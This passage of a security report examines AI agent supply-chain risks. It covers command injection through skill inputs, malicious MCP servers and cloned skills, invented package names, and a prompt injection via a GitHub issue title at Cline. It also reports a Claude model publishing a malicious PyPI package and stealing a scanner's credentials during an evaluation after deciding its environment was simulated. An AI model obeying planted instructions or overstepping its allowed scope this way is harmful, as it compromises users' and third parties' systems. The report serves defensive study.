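Altogether, 381 skills (0.8% of the registry) had a reachable dependency vulnerability, a confirmed flaw in their own code or a confirmed credential leak. They had 529,181 downloads in total, but the study doesn't show that anyone attacked a user through them.

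### Why the agent's shell was the main weakness

In the live test, the agent ran the planted command with 97 of the 200 skills (48.5%), but the command reached a flaw in the skill itself in only ten of the 200 (5.0%).

A simplified travel skill from the study illustrates the gap. It instructs the agent to run a script with a destination city as input, which the agent takes from the content it is processing. An attacker sends a travel-approval email and fills the destination field with text that a shell, the program that interprets typed commands, would treat as a command. The agent copies this text into its command line and passes the whole line to the shell. Because the shell acts on certain characters before it starts the program named on the line, it runs the attacker's command before the travel script. Even a carefully written script can't prevent this.

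One file in the real skill behind the example puts unchecked travel details into system commands in nine places. But the commands in the skill's SKILL.md bypass that file, and in the live tests the agent's shell ran the planted command before any of the skill's code started.

To confirm that the shell was responsible, Li and colleagues ran the 97 skills again with two different tools. With the ordinary shell tool, 92 of the attacks worked again. With a tool that ran programs without a shell, passing the program's name and each argument separately, only ten did. The manual review had confirmed a flaw in all ten of those skills.

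The agent ran the planted command with 41 of the 70 skills that had a confirmed flaw (59%) and with 56 of the 130 that didn't (43%). A company that used only the skills without a confirmed flaw would therefore have avoided fewer than half of the successful attacks.

A fix is most useful in the framework's command tool, because one change there covers every skill the agent runs. This change resembles the standard remedy for SQL injection. The planted text would still reach the model, which might book the wrong city, but the shell would no longer execute the text. The ten remaining skills need fixes from their authors, who should check the input as soon as the script receives it.

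The model is an unreliable filter. In a small pilot, it often cleaned up suspicious city names, and none of the nine attacks through such fields worked. But it passed on web addresses and dates unchanged, and attacks through those fields succeeded. In the main test, another 21 skills became exploitable when the planted text told the agent to copy the value exactly.

The 48.5% comes from a sample of skills that Li and colleagues' software had already flagged, so it doesn't measure the overall risk of using a ClawHub skill. The agent also ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and newer models may refuse more of the planted instructions. The shell weakness depends on how the framework runs commands, so it is likely to last longer than the exact rate.

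The 5.0% is probably too low, because another 18 skills passed the planted text to the suspect code but stopped when a package was missing, and the researchers didn't run them again. The screening of the skills' own code covered only Python and JavaScript, so the 315 confirmed flaws exclude any in other languages. The manual review also involved judgement, and the two researchers agreed only moderately well when the second labelled all 848 cases, mainly because it was often unclear whether the agent or the person running it controlled a particular setting.

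### A tool server that copied emails

Other authors add harmful code on purpose. In September 2025, the security company Koi reported that an npm package called postmark-mcp was stealing email. The package was a tool server that let agents send messages through Postmark, an email service. In version 1.0.16, the package's developer added one line that sent a blind copy of every message to an outside address. Postmark said that it had nothing to do with the package and had not published its own MCP server on npm.

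The model called the tool with the right recipient and text, and the server added the hidden recipient afterwards. A person who approved each email before the agent sent it would have seen nothing wrong.

Snyk dates the package's first version to 15 September, and The Hacker News (2025) dates the malicious version, 1.0.16, to 17 September, so the package was clean for about two days. Accounts of the case tend to suggest that the attacker built trust slowly. Koi stresses that fifteen versions worked perfectly and warns that a tool can be legitimate for months before it becomes malicious. But all fifteen were released within those two days, so the number of versions was poor evidence of how long the package had been safe.

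The number of victims is unknown, and the figures below are based on downloads rather than confirmed cases of stolen email. Koi's estimate of 300 organisations assumes that 20% of 1,500 weekly downloads led to active use, each in a separate organisation. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* gives about 1,640 downloads in total before the package disappeared.

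The developer deleted the package after Koi got in touch, but existing users' servers would have kept copying messages until the users removed the package themselves.

Koi called this the first malicious MCP server found in real use. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026), an entry in a public database of vulnerabilities and malicious packages, describes a later npm package that imitated the official MCP server for the Postgres database. It sent details of the machine to an outsider during installation, before any agent could have called a tool.

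### Cloned skills on skills.sh

In August 2026, Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* described a longer campaign on the skills.sh registry. The attacker copied the skills for Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and published them under a similar name.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 July | The attacker copies Paperclip's source code |
| 5 July | The copied skills, still clean, appear on skills.sh |
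| 11 July | The attacker adds malicious setup instructions |
| 1 August | Zenity Labs notices the skills |
| 2 August | The skills and the code behind them are gone from skills.sh and GitHub |

Anyone who reviewed the skills in the first six days would have found exact copies of harmless ones. Even after 11 July, the main files described legitimate tasks. The malicious command was in a second document, which the agent was supposed to open only when it needed to install Paperclip. An agent that followed the instructions would download a program that searched more than 100 locations for passwords and keys and sent what it found to the attacker.

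The same attacker also put two malicious packages on PyPI that July. Security researchers spotted one in less than two hours and the other within an hour, but the skills stayed up for three weeks after they turned malicious. One campaign isn't enough to compare the registries fairly, though it suggests that people were watching PyPI far more closely.

The skills had more than 1.7 million installs in total. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* pairs that number with the word "victims" in its headline, but explains that the installs don't represent unique users. Zenity Labs says it doesn't know how many victims there were.

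The 1.7 million total probably counts many installations several times. Individual skills had install counts close to 300,000, and six skills with about 283,000 each would account for the whole total. On 11 July, the leading skill had 7,800 installs and the six together had 46,600, almost exactly six times as many. The most likely explanation is that people or automated systems usually installed all six at once.

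Even 283,000 installs would not mean 283,000 victims, because some came before the skills became malicious, and the malware needed a trigger, such as an agent following the setup instructions. Zenity Labs therefore advises users to treat a machine as compromised if the malicious program ran, and otherwise to investigate.

### How common malicious skills are

The security company ESET (2026) analysed about 900,000 skills between March and May 2026. It considered 25,000 suspicious and blocked more than 3,000 as malicious. Palmer (2026), in *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools*, reports this as a significant rise from about 600 malicious skills at the start.

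| | Start of the period | End of the period |
|---|---|---|
| Skills scanned | 60,000 | Almost 900,000 |
| Suspicious | About 10,000 (17%) | Over 25,000 (2.8%) |
| Malicious | About 600 (1.0%) | Over 3,000 (0.3%) |

The number of malicious skills ESET found rose fivefold, but the number of skills it scanned rose fifteenfold, so the malicious share fell by about two-thirds. The figures therefore don't show that a typical skill became more likely to be malicious. They don't prove that skills became safer either, because ESET may have started with the registries or skills that looked most dangerous.

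ESET's "malicious" category is also broader than it sounds. It includes skills for attacking other people's networks, which may not harm the person who installs them. One blocked skill used an API key to analyse videos, and ESET was concerned that the author could later change the instructions and steal the key. That concern is reasonable, but it would apply to many ordinary skills.

Unit 42 cites a February 2026 analysis by Bitdefender Labs that found malicious payloads in about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it examined from the platform's first few weeks, about 50 times ESET's final rate. Bitdefender and ESET looked at different skills at different times and may have used different definitions, so neither figure is a good estimate for skills in general.

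As with model files, a malicious skill can be widely installed even if few skills are malicious. Zenity (2026) announced that it had found dozens of other malicious skills, one of which had more than 250,000 installs and had gone undetected for several months. Another was written to make the agent change its standing instructions so that it would reinstall the skill if somebody deleted it. Zenity made the announcement to launch a skill-testing service and didn't say how many skills it had tested, so its findings show what malicious skills can do but not how common they are.

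### What an approval covers

If a company approves a skill by name, the publisher can change its contents after the approval. It is safer to save a copy of everything the reviewer read, including the secondary documents, and let the agent load only that copy. A company that had copied the Paperclip clones before 11 July would not have received the malicious instructions.

Even a saved copy of a skill can start behaving differently. The malicious setup document told the agent to fetch a program from the attacker's server, and the attacker could replace that program without changing the skill. ESET also found a skill designed to modify itself. Its author may have meant it to adapt to the user, but the version that runs after a month may not be the one that somebody reviewed, even if the publisher never releases an update.

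For a remote tool server, the company can save only the list of tools and their descriptions, but this is still worth doing. Errico and colleagues recommend blocking any new tool until an administrator approves it, which would stop an agent from gaining the ability to delete things unnoticed. This approval step wouldn't catch a change in how an existing tool works. The developer of postmark-mcp didn't need to add a tool or change a description to start copying emails, and the invoice company's accounting vendor wouldn't need to do so to change how its tools behave.

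## Agents that install and publish packages

An agent with a shell tool can also add components to itself. Suppose a supplier sends the invoice agent a spreadsheet in an old format that none of its libraries can open. The hosted model can generate a command to install a package that reads the format, and the framework can run the command within seconds. The company then has a dependency that nobody there chose. Coding agents install packages routinely, because writing software usually requires them.

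Installing an npm package is itself dangerous, because the package can include a script that runs during installation, possibly before the model has read any of its code.

Human developers also pick bad packages, but agents built on the same model tend to make the same choice when they get the same task, so one bad suggestion can reach many companies. Attackers can also test a lure before they deploy it, as Pezo (2026) points out in *Claude adds malware to crypto agent*, a report for the security company ReversingLabs. They can keep rewriting a package's description until the model recommends the package, which they can't do with a particular human developer.

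### Package names that models invent

Models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. The installation then fails, which is only a nuisance. But an attacker who notices the invented name can register it and wait for the model to suggest it to somebody else, an attack that security researchers call slopsquatting.

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) measured how often models invent package names. Sixteen models generated 576,000 Python and JavaScript code samples from Stack Overflow questions and from tasks based on the descriptions of popular packages. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models.

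In the study, presented at USENIX Security in 2025, about one in twenty packages recommended by the commercial models tested did not exist. The often-quoted figure of a fifth is the rate across all models, which Vaughan (2026) gives as 19.7%. It is close to the open-source average because open-source models supplied most of the package names. For the two averages to combine to 19.7%, commercial models can have supplied only about an eighth of the names.

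In the same study, researchers took 500 prompts that had already produced an invented package name and reran each one ten times. In the reruns, 43% of the invented names came back every time (IT Brew, 2025). This figure doesn't apply to prompts in general, but it suggests that an attacker can predict many of the names worth registering.

All 16 models date from 2023 and 2024. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 answers. In November, Churilov checked the package names against the live registries and counted a name as invented only if no package had that name when the model produced it.

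| Model | Invented share of Python packages | Invented share of JavaScript packages | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.38% | 2.04% | 3.63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.13% | 1.67% | 4.09% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.64% | 2.74% | 4.77% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.51% | 2.93% | 4.80% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.95% | 2.67% | 5.02% |

Commercial models have improved little, since the best one in the older study already had a rate of 3.59%. Open-weight models have improved much more, although DeepSeek V3.2 is the only one among the five tested. The true rates may be somewhat higher, because the prompts have been public since January 2025 and the models may have trained on them. The five don't include newer models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.

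Small models that people run themselves can invent package names much more often. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that 35.6% of the Python packages named by a DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters did not exist. For a 6.7-billion-parameter version, the figure was 12.6% in Python but 44.8% in Rust. A company that moves a coding agent to a small local model to save money may therefore get a hallucination rate that the leading models last had years ago.

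### Names that several models share

The five models Churilov tested invented 2,282 distinct package names, and all five invented 104 of them. Those 104 are fewer than 5% of the names but account for about 42% of the times a model mentioned an invented package (2,699 of 6,363). An attacker could therefore reach users of several providers by registering only a few names.

*WildCode Revisited* (2025) seems to conflict with this result. It found 47 invented names among the 403 Python modules that five newer models used, and concluded that these models mostly make isolated mistakes. Both results can be true, because most distinct names may appear only once even if a few shared ones recur often, and a sample of 403 modules is too small to find many of the shared ones.

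An earlier version of Churilov's paper reported 127 shared names, a number that Vaughan's post attributes to the older study. That count was too high, partly because a Python package's import name can differ from its installation name. For instance, a program that imports "yaml" needs the package PyYAML, so a model that correctly writes that import hasn't invented a package name.

Attackers can't use every shared name, because four of the 104 belong to a part of npm that an organisation owns and PyPI's naming rules block others. Few people seem to be trying to exploit these names so far. Within about six months, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 names, or 1.1%. At least one of those packages contained malware, but Churilov did not inspect the contents of 22. Researchers also register names to stop attackers from using them.

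If a model invents 4% of the packages it names, and the invented names that have since been registered come up as often as the rest, these figures imply that roughly one suggestion in 2,300 leads to a registered name. That's a small risk for the invoice company, and most of those packages may be harmless. Across 100,000 suggestions, though, about 44 would lead to such a name, and attackers could raise that number by registering more names, which is free.

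### Checking the registry first

Churilov's rates don't apply to agents that look packages up before using them. These agents probably act on fewer invented names, if only because a failed installation returns an error and the model can try again. They can still invent packages, and the security vendor TrendAI has published an example, but one example isn't enough to estimate how often this happens.

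A lookup also provides less security than it seems to. If the package doesn't exist, installing it would have failed anyway. If an attacker has registered the name, the lookup finds a package and the agent installs it. Spracklen and colleagues made this point about checking names against a list of known packages. The lookup is most useful when the agent writes code or instructions for someone to run later, because it can catch an invented name before an attacker registers it.

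*PackMonitor* (2026) proposes checking package names while the model is still generating its answer. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) describes a coding agent that extracts package names from the finished answer, matches import names to installation names, and uses data about each package to judge whether it looks safe. If a name fails, the agent asks the model again at a higher temperature, which makes its output more random, and eventually passes the task to another model. More randomness may well produce a different name, but it doesn't make that name more likely to be real. Checking data about the package is more promising, because a package registered yesterday by an unknown publisher deserves suspicion even though it exists.

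### react-codeshift

An invented package name can last much longer once it is in a file that people copy. On 17 October 2025, someone added 47 skills written by a language model to a GitHub repository. At least two contained a command to run react-codeshift, an npm package that didn't exist. The name looks like a blend of two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod.

*Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* describes how Eriksen, working for Aikido, found the package name and registered it on 14 January 2026, before an attacker could. By then, 237 repositories referred to it. Nearly all were direct copies of the first one, and one user had put the skill into more than 30 repositories. The count therefore reflects one mistake copied many times, and it doesn't show how many people used the skill.

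The new package had about 74 downloads on its first day, which Eriksen attributes to automated mirrors and scanners. Over the next five days it had 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3. Eriksen concludes that these 12 downloads came from agents following the skill, because unused packages normally drop to zero after the first day. That's plausible, but download statistics don't identify who or what ran the command, so the downloads could also have come from people following the same instructions by hand.

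Models also kept suggesting huggingface-cli, another invented package name. In *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, Willison describes a test in which the researcher Bar Lanyado published a harmless package under that name. It had 30,000 downloads in three months, or about 330 a day. Some of these downloads were surely automated, but scanners alone are unlikely to explain a rate so far above react-codeshift's.

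Better models wouldn't have solved the react-codeshift problem, because even a model that never invents a package can follow a skill that names an invented one. An attacker can also write such a skill on purpose. Vaughan describes "dependency steering", an attack published in May 2026 by Liu et al. (not the team that tested model routers), in which a malicious skill influences which package a coding agent chooses.

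### PromptMink

PromptMink is ReversingLabs' name for malware that attackers spread through packages for cryptocurrency developers. A bait package offered useful functions and contained no malicious code, but it depended on a second package that stole passwords and wallet keys. When npm removed one of the malicious packages on 7 October 2025, the attackers published the same code under a new name that day and made the bait package depend on it, so the bait package kept whatever reputation it had built up.

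The campaign grew to more than 300 versions of 60 packages over seven months. ReversingLabs attributes it to Famous Chollima, a group linked to North Korea, based on its targets, servers and earlier methods.

Pezo suggests that the real targets may have been coding agents. The packages had long, boastful documentation that called them ideal for particular tasks, and Pezo found two projects in which an agent seems to have used one. In January 2026, a bot called Zora posted on Moltbook, a site where agents discuss their work, that a bait package had a function the bot needed to create a cryptocurrency. On 28 February, a commit that listed Claude Opus as a co-author added the same package to a trading agent called openpaw-graveyard.

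The malware and the commit are well documented, but Claude's role in choosing the package isn't. A co-author line shows at most that somebody used Claude while preparing the change. The developer may have asked for the package by name, or Claude may have found and recommended it. A record of the session could settle this, but Pezo's report doesn't include one. Co-author lines are also easy to fake, and Panther found that attackers in a related campaign forged the authorship of commits. Nothing suggests that anyone forged this co-author line, since the project appears to have been a victim.

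Zora's post is better evidence that an agent chose the package, because it gives a reason for the choice, but it's still the bot's own account. The report also claims that the packages have fooled coding agents more often than people, but two cases can't support that without a count of the people who installed the packages.

The case does show a weakness in reviewing only the package an agent proposes. A reviewer who read every line of the bait package would have found nothing malicious unless they also checked its dependencies.

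### The Cline release

Cline, the coding agent whose settings files came up earlier, is an npm package. In December 2025, its maintainers set up an agent to read new GitHub issues, which are users' bug reports and requests. The agent ran on Claude and could use a shell. Two months later, somebody published an unauthorised version of Cline.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline adds the issue-reading agent |
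| 1 January 2026 | Security researcher Adnan Khan privately reports a weakness in it |
| 31 January to 3 February | Cline's nightly release job fails in ways that suggest tampering |
| 9 February | Khan publishes the weakness, and Cline removes the agent within 30 minutes |
| 10 February | An anonymous person tells Khan that they hold working Cline credentials |
| 11 February | Cline says it has revoked all the old credentials |
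| 17 February | Somebody uses an old npm credential to publish Cline 2.3.0 |

Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and its title was inserted directly into the agent's prompt. In *Clinejection*, Khan (adnanthekhan) describes testing this on a copy of the repository. A title with planted instructions led Claude to install a package that Khan controlled, and the package's installation script ran immediately. Khan reports that every attempt worked but doesn't give the number of attempts.

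The agent had no release credentials, and its job could read Cline's code but not change it. However, the job shared a cache with the nightly release job. A cache stores files for later jobs to reuse, so code running in one job could leave altered files for the other to load. The nightly job held credentials for publishing Cline, and those credentials also worked for ordinary releases. An attacker could therefore use an issue title to send malicious code to Cline's users without having permission to change Cline's code.

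It isn't certain that the thief took this route. Khan calls it the most obvious explanation for the failed release jobs but leaves open how the intruder got in. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the credential was stolen. In Cline's *Post-mortem*, Rizwan (2026) explains what an attacker could have done with the agent but gives no evidence of what this attacker did.

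The unauthorised version was available for about eight hours. It differed from the previous release only in its version number and an added script that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent. A researcher at Endor Labs, quoted by The Hacker News (2026), considered the overall impact low, but the intruder could have put almost anything in the script. A one-day delay before installing new releases would also have blocked this version.

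Cline could have prevented the release even after the theft by deleting the stolen npm token. When it replaced its credentials on 9 February, it deleted the wrong token, then checked a management page that showed no active tokens. LiteLLM later made a similar mistake when it didn't cancel a key. Rizwan says Cline now tests whether the old credential still works.

Cline had limited the agent's GitHub permissions, which would have been a reasonable precaution if the agent could only read and reply to issues. But the agent also had access to a shell, which made those limits much less useful. Rizwan describes giving a model a shell while it reads strangers' text as "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

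### A package published by a model

Agents can also publish malicious packages without anyone asking them to attack a real target. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The prompts described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected.

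In one exercise, Claude Mythos 5 found setup instructions for a fictional company's developers. The instructions named a Python package that nobody had published, so the model published a malicious one under that name on the real PyPI. Slopsquatting exploits the same weakness, except that the missing name comes from a model's mistake instead of a document. Neither PyPI nor npm reviews a newcomer's first upload, and the model's main difficulty was getting an email address to open an account.

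PyPI's automated security systems removed the package after about an hour, but it had already run on 15 real systems. One was a security company's scanner, which installed new packages to check them for malware. The package stole the scanner's credentials, and the model used them to get further into the company's systems. This case shows that some scanners run the packages they download and hold credentials worth stealing, although Eriksen had discounted react-codeshift's first-day downloads because he attributed them to mirrors and scanners.

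Early in the run, the model wrote in its reasoning that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet connection was real. It then concluded that the environment was simulated, partly because the date was in 2026. An instruction not to attack real systems would have given little protection, because the model had misjudged which systems were real. A network block would have prevented the model from publishing the package, whatever it concluded about the environment.

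Anthropic found these incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs, but one malicious package in that many runs isn't a useful estimate of how often agents would publish malware, because most of the runs may never have offered the opportunity. The model was also running without the monitoring and filters that Anthropic uses for its public models. Anthropic says these would have blocked the attack, but it hasn't published a test of that claim. When it disclosed the incidents, it was still arranging an outside review by the evaluation organisation METR.

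## Checks made before a component runs

Installing a package can run its code, so some checks have to happen before installation. npm used to run packages' installation scripts automatically, but The Hacker News (2026) reports that npm 12 turns them off by default. That default would have blocked the script in the unauthorised Cline release. It wouldn't have stopped the malware that attackers put in dforge-mcp, a tool server, in September 2026, because that malware started only when somebody launched the server (Infosecurity Magazine, *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*, 2026).

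Turning off scripts gives other checks time to work, but if agents install the packages, those checks have to be automatic because few companies could review so many by hand. Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026) cites an estimate by the security company Bloom that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical machine and close to 350 on a developer's, not counting dependencies.

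### Pinning by hash

A lockfile lists the exact version and hash of every package a program needs, including transitive dependencies. The installer computes the hash of each file it downloads and stops if the hash differs from the one in the lockfile. With a modern hash function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

If the invoice agent's lockfile had listed LiteLLM 1.82.6, the agent would not have installed either malicious March version, even when PyPI offered one as the latest. Many projects don't have this protection. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026) cites research by Decan and Mens, who found that most dependency rules accept compatible new releases automatically.

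A matching hash shows only that the file hasn't changed since somebody recorded the hash. The poisoned version of dforge-mcp, 0.2.21, was the latest for just under 36 minutes, and a developer who created a lockfile in that time would have pinned the malware. The security firm CloudSEK therefore advises treating any lockfile that lists 0.2.21 as a warning sign.

A lockfile also covers only what it lists, so it wouldn't have covered the program that the cloned Paperclip skills told agents to download, or the GitHub actions in a build. Some teams pinned actions to specific commits before the Trivy attack, according to *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (Rahman, Acar and colleagues, 2026), a summary of a September 2025 meeting of ten practitioners from eight organisations.

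### Waiting before installing a new release

A minimum release age, often called a cooldown, makes the installer refuse any version that has been public for less than a set time. The installer checks only the version's publication date, not its code. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption* lists Dependabot, pnpm, Yarn, Bun, npm and uv among the tools that added this feature in 2025 and 2026. A cooldown in Dependabot covers only the updates Dependabot proposes, whereas one in the package manager can also cover packages that an agent installs by itself.

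Suppose the invoice company had set a seven-day delay. The attackers published the first malicious version of agent-framework at 20:35 UTC on 17 November, so the company's installer would have blocked it until 20:35 UTC on 24 November. PyPI removed both malicious versions within about 45 minutes, so the company would never have installed either.

The same rule would also have stopped the company from installing LiteLLM 1.83.7, which fixed the database flaw, for a week, leaving its proxy open to attack.

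A rough calculation shows when the delay is worth this cost. A build that fetched the latest LiteLLM once a day at a random time had about a 17% chance of installing malware in 2026, and the delay would have removed that risk. The fixes for the three proxy flaws described earlier came in two releases, so the delay would have added 14 days of exposure. If q is the daily chance that somebody breaks in through a public flaw the company hasn't fixed, the added risk is

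1 − (1 − q)^14

This reaches 17% when q is about 1.3%. If both kinds of break-in do equal harm, the delay is worthwhile below that rate even without an exception for security fixes. Just after a flaw becomes public, q might well exceed 1.3% a day for a proxy that anyone on the internet can reach, but probably not for one inside a company network. Letting verified security fixes through at once removes most of the risk the delay adds.

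Nesbitt (2026), in *package managers need to cool down*, reports that William Woodruff examined ten supply chain attacks and found that eight had windows of opportunity shorter than a week. Ten cases are too few for a precise rate, and the sample probably leaves out some of the longest-lasting attacks because it can include only those that somebody noticed. A seven-day delay would not have stopped the Paperclip clones, which stayed up for three weeks after turning malicious.

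### Finding malware before users install it

In *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, Paterson objects that a company that waits to install a release relies on others to install it first and discover the problem. For example, a crash at FutureSearch exposed the malware in LiteLLM, and that crash would have come a week later if everyone had waited a week.

But somebody can also inspect a release without installing it. Desimone (2026), in *How we caught the Axios supply chain attack*, describes a monitor built at the security company Elastic in an afternoon:

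1. The monitor watches PyPI and npm for new releases of the 15,000 most downloaded packages.
2. It downloads the new version and the previous one without installing either.
3. It lists the differences between them.
4. A language model judges whether the changes look malicious.
5. If the verdict is malicious, the monitor sends an alert.

Desimone used the malicious Telnyx release to write the model's instructions and left the monitor running over a weekend. On Monday night, it flagged a new version of Axios, a very popular npm package. Attackers had taken over a maintainer's account and added a dependency that installed malware.

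This shows that a monitor can find a serious attack without running any of the code, but not that it can do so before anyone is harmed. When Desimone contacted colleagues, they were already responding to an alert from an Elastic machine that had installed the package. The monitor's finding explained how that machine had become infected. Desimone doesn't say how many minutes passed between the release and the alert.

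The monitor produced no false alarms, but the test lasted only a weekend. It checked dozens of releases an hour. At 30 an hour for three days, that would be about 2,000 releases, and no false alarms in 2,000 is compatible with a true rate of 0.15%, or about one a day. Desimone also warns that the instructions may fit the Telnyx example too closely. An attacker could add text to a release to make the model classify it as harmless. The model would then miss the malware, but it couldn't run anything because it could only read files.

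Even a quick discovery can come too late for people who update immediately. An outside researcher spotted 84 malicious versions of the TanStack npm packages within 20 minutes in May 2026, according to AppSec Santa (2026). The LiteLLM discovery took 69 minutes from the first upload. Help Net Security's *Microsoft shortens NuGet API key lifetime to improve supply chain security* (2026) quotes Microsoft as saying that users activated a malicious release of Nx Console, a developer tool, 6,000 times in 36 minutes.

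A release delay and a monitor work well together, because the delay gives the monitor time to find the malware. Registries can also scan a release before anyone can install it. npm lets maintainers stage a release for approval, and GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) announced that maintainers can approve a staged release only after a malware scan has finished. Scanning first answers the free-rider objection better than asking some users to install first, though only for malware the scan recognises.

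### Signatures and provenance

Provenance lets a user check where a package came from. On npm, it usually comes with trusted publishing, which replaces stored passwords and long-lived tokens:

1. The maintainer tells npm which repository and which workflow file (a script for an automated build) may publish the package.
2. When the workflow runs, GitHub gives it a signed identity token.
3. npm compares the token with the maintainer's settings and returns a publishing credential that expires within minutes.
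4. The workflow also uses its identity to obtain a certificate from Sigstore, a signing service. It signs an attestation naming the repository, workflow and commit, and Sigstore records it in a public log.
5. A user's installer can verify the signature and check that the attestation names the expected repository.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework for grading how trustworthy such records are. Build Level 1 requires provenance to exist. Level 2 requires a hosted build service to sign it. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds from one another and keep its signing keys away from the build steps.

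A provenance check would have helped against some attacks in 2026 and failed against others:

| Malicious release | How the attackers published it | Would a provenance check have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March | Uploaded it directly to PyPI with a stolen credential | Yes, if LiteLLM had published provenance and users had required it |
| TanStack, May | Took an identity token from a running release job | No |
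| Red Hat packages, June | Added a fake release workflow to temporary branches | Only if users had also checked the branch |
| keyv, August | Took over a GitHub account and changed the main branch | No |
| dforge-mcp, September | Used stolen access to change the main branch | No |
| LiteLLM, October | Used two engineers' tokens to run the release pipeline | No |

The TanStack attack exploited a weakness similar to the one Khan found at Cline. The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (2026) reports that the attackers poisoned a cache that the project's release job later loaded. Their code then took the job's identity token from memory and published the malware with valid Level 3 provenance. SLSA (2026), the project behind the provenance framework, concedes that valid provenance didn't protect against this attack. The wider campaign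 also compromised packages from Mistral AI, which makes models, and Guardrails AI, which makes safeguards for them.

In the Red Hat case, Boost Security's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026) found that every trust control had passed because npm accepted a workflow filename from any branch. Requiring releases to come from the main branch would have blocked this one, but it wouldn't have helped with keyv or dforge-mcp, where the attackers changed the main branch. SC Media's *Inside the fourth wave of the Shai-Hulud npm worm*, a commentary on the keyv attack, notes that the keyv attestation was accurate even though the build it certified was poisoned.

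A valid signature shows who or what signed a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the signer was honest or still in control of the account. Signatures are worth requiring because they stop attackers who have only an upload token and help investigators trace a bad release. A company should still apply its release delay and scan to signed packages.

Adoption is incomplete. Commit's *Half of npm's Top Packages Don't Use Trusted Publishing* (2026) takes its headline figure from only 27 very popular packages, so the share across npm could be quite different. At the September 2025 summit, many participants were unsure how to apply the SLSA levels, and many teams still found it difficult to verify provenance at scale.

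Reproducible builds offer a more direct check, in which two separate systems build the same source code and the results should be identical. Comparing builds could have exposed the March version of LiteLLM, whose malware wasn't in the public source. The summit's participants wanted reproducible builds but said few teams could produce them consistently. The check also misses malicious code in the source itself, because both builds would contain it.

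Publishers can similarly sign a model by signing the hashes of its weights, tokenizer, templates and any accompanying code. Requiring OpenAI's signature would have blocked the fake Privacy Filter on Hugging Face, but accepting any valid signature might not have, since the attacker could have signed the files too. Signing also can't reveal a backdoor that the signer trained into the model. Rahman and colleagues report that a new idea at the summit was to extend provenance to models, datasets and fine-tuning, including a record of where the training data came from. Such a record would be more informative than a signature alone, but buyers would still have to trust whoever wrote it.

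### The npm trusted-publishing flaw

In October 2026, Bloom disclosed a flaw in how npm identified the repositories it trusted (The Hacker News, *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking*, 2026). GitHub gives each repository a name and a numeric ID that stays the same if the owner renames the repository. The identity token includes this ID, but until a package's first release from a repository, npm checked only the name and so did not verify who owned the repository.

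A maintainer might set up trusted publishing for a repository, rename the repository before publishing from it, and forget to update npm. Anyone can then create a new repository under the old name and add a workflow file with the expected filename. Because the repository name and filename match npm's settings, npm gives the attacker a credential to publish the maintainer's package, without the attacker having to steal anything.

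Bloom tested the whole attack on its own package and counted more than 1,500 exposed packages. Together they had over a million downloads a month, an average of roughly 670 each, so most were probably minor. GitHub retires some popular repository names when their owners leave them, and Bloom excluded names that an attacker couldn't claim from its count. Myers says it's unknown whether anyone used the flaw in a real attack.

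A release published this way carries a valid attestation. Help Net Security recommends checking that the attestation names the repository the project is supposed to come from, but this check may not reveal the attack. The attacker's repository has the project's old name, so a user who relies on an old link or outdated documentation could see a match.

Bloom reported the flaw on 6 June, and GitHub, which owns npm, confirmed it three days later. GitHub announced a fix on 2 October. A new trusted-publishing configuration now expires after 48 hours unless the maintainer publishes from it, and the first successful release ties it to the repository's permanent identity. An attacker who claims an abandoned name months later can therefore no longer use the configuration. Bloom says npm's connection to GitLab, another code-hosting service, has the same weakness.

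GitHub (2026) had already announced in April that the tokens its workflows use to log in to cloud services would include permanent IDs, because a new owner of a recycled name might otherwise gain access to the old owner's cloud resources. npm received the same IDs in its tokens but ignored them before the first release.

### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials lists a system's components, their versions and usually their suppliers and hashes. CycloneDX and SPDX are the two main formats, and both can also describe AI models and datasets. Software can compare the list with databases of known flaws and malicious releases.

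A bill of materials would have made the response to the malicious LiteLLM versions quicker and safer, though it wouldn't have kept them out. A company could have searched its lists for versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, including copies that another framework had installed, without starting Python, which might have triggered the malware.

The list is useful only if it matches what is running. Many lists are built from developers' declarations of dependencies, which on ClawHub were mostly missing and sometimes far too long. An agent can also make the list out of date by installing a package during a task. Someone therefore has to generate the list from the finished system and update it when the system changes.

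Even an accurate list may name the hosted model without showing which resellers handle the prompts, and it usually doesn't show how each component is configured. For a downloaded model, the entry can record a base model and training data, but the publisher supplies that information and the buyer often can't check it.

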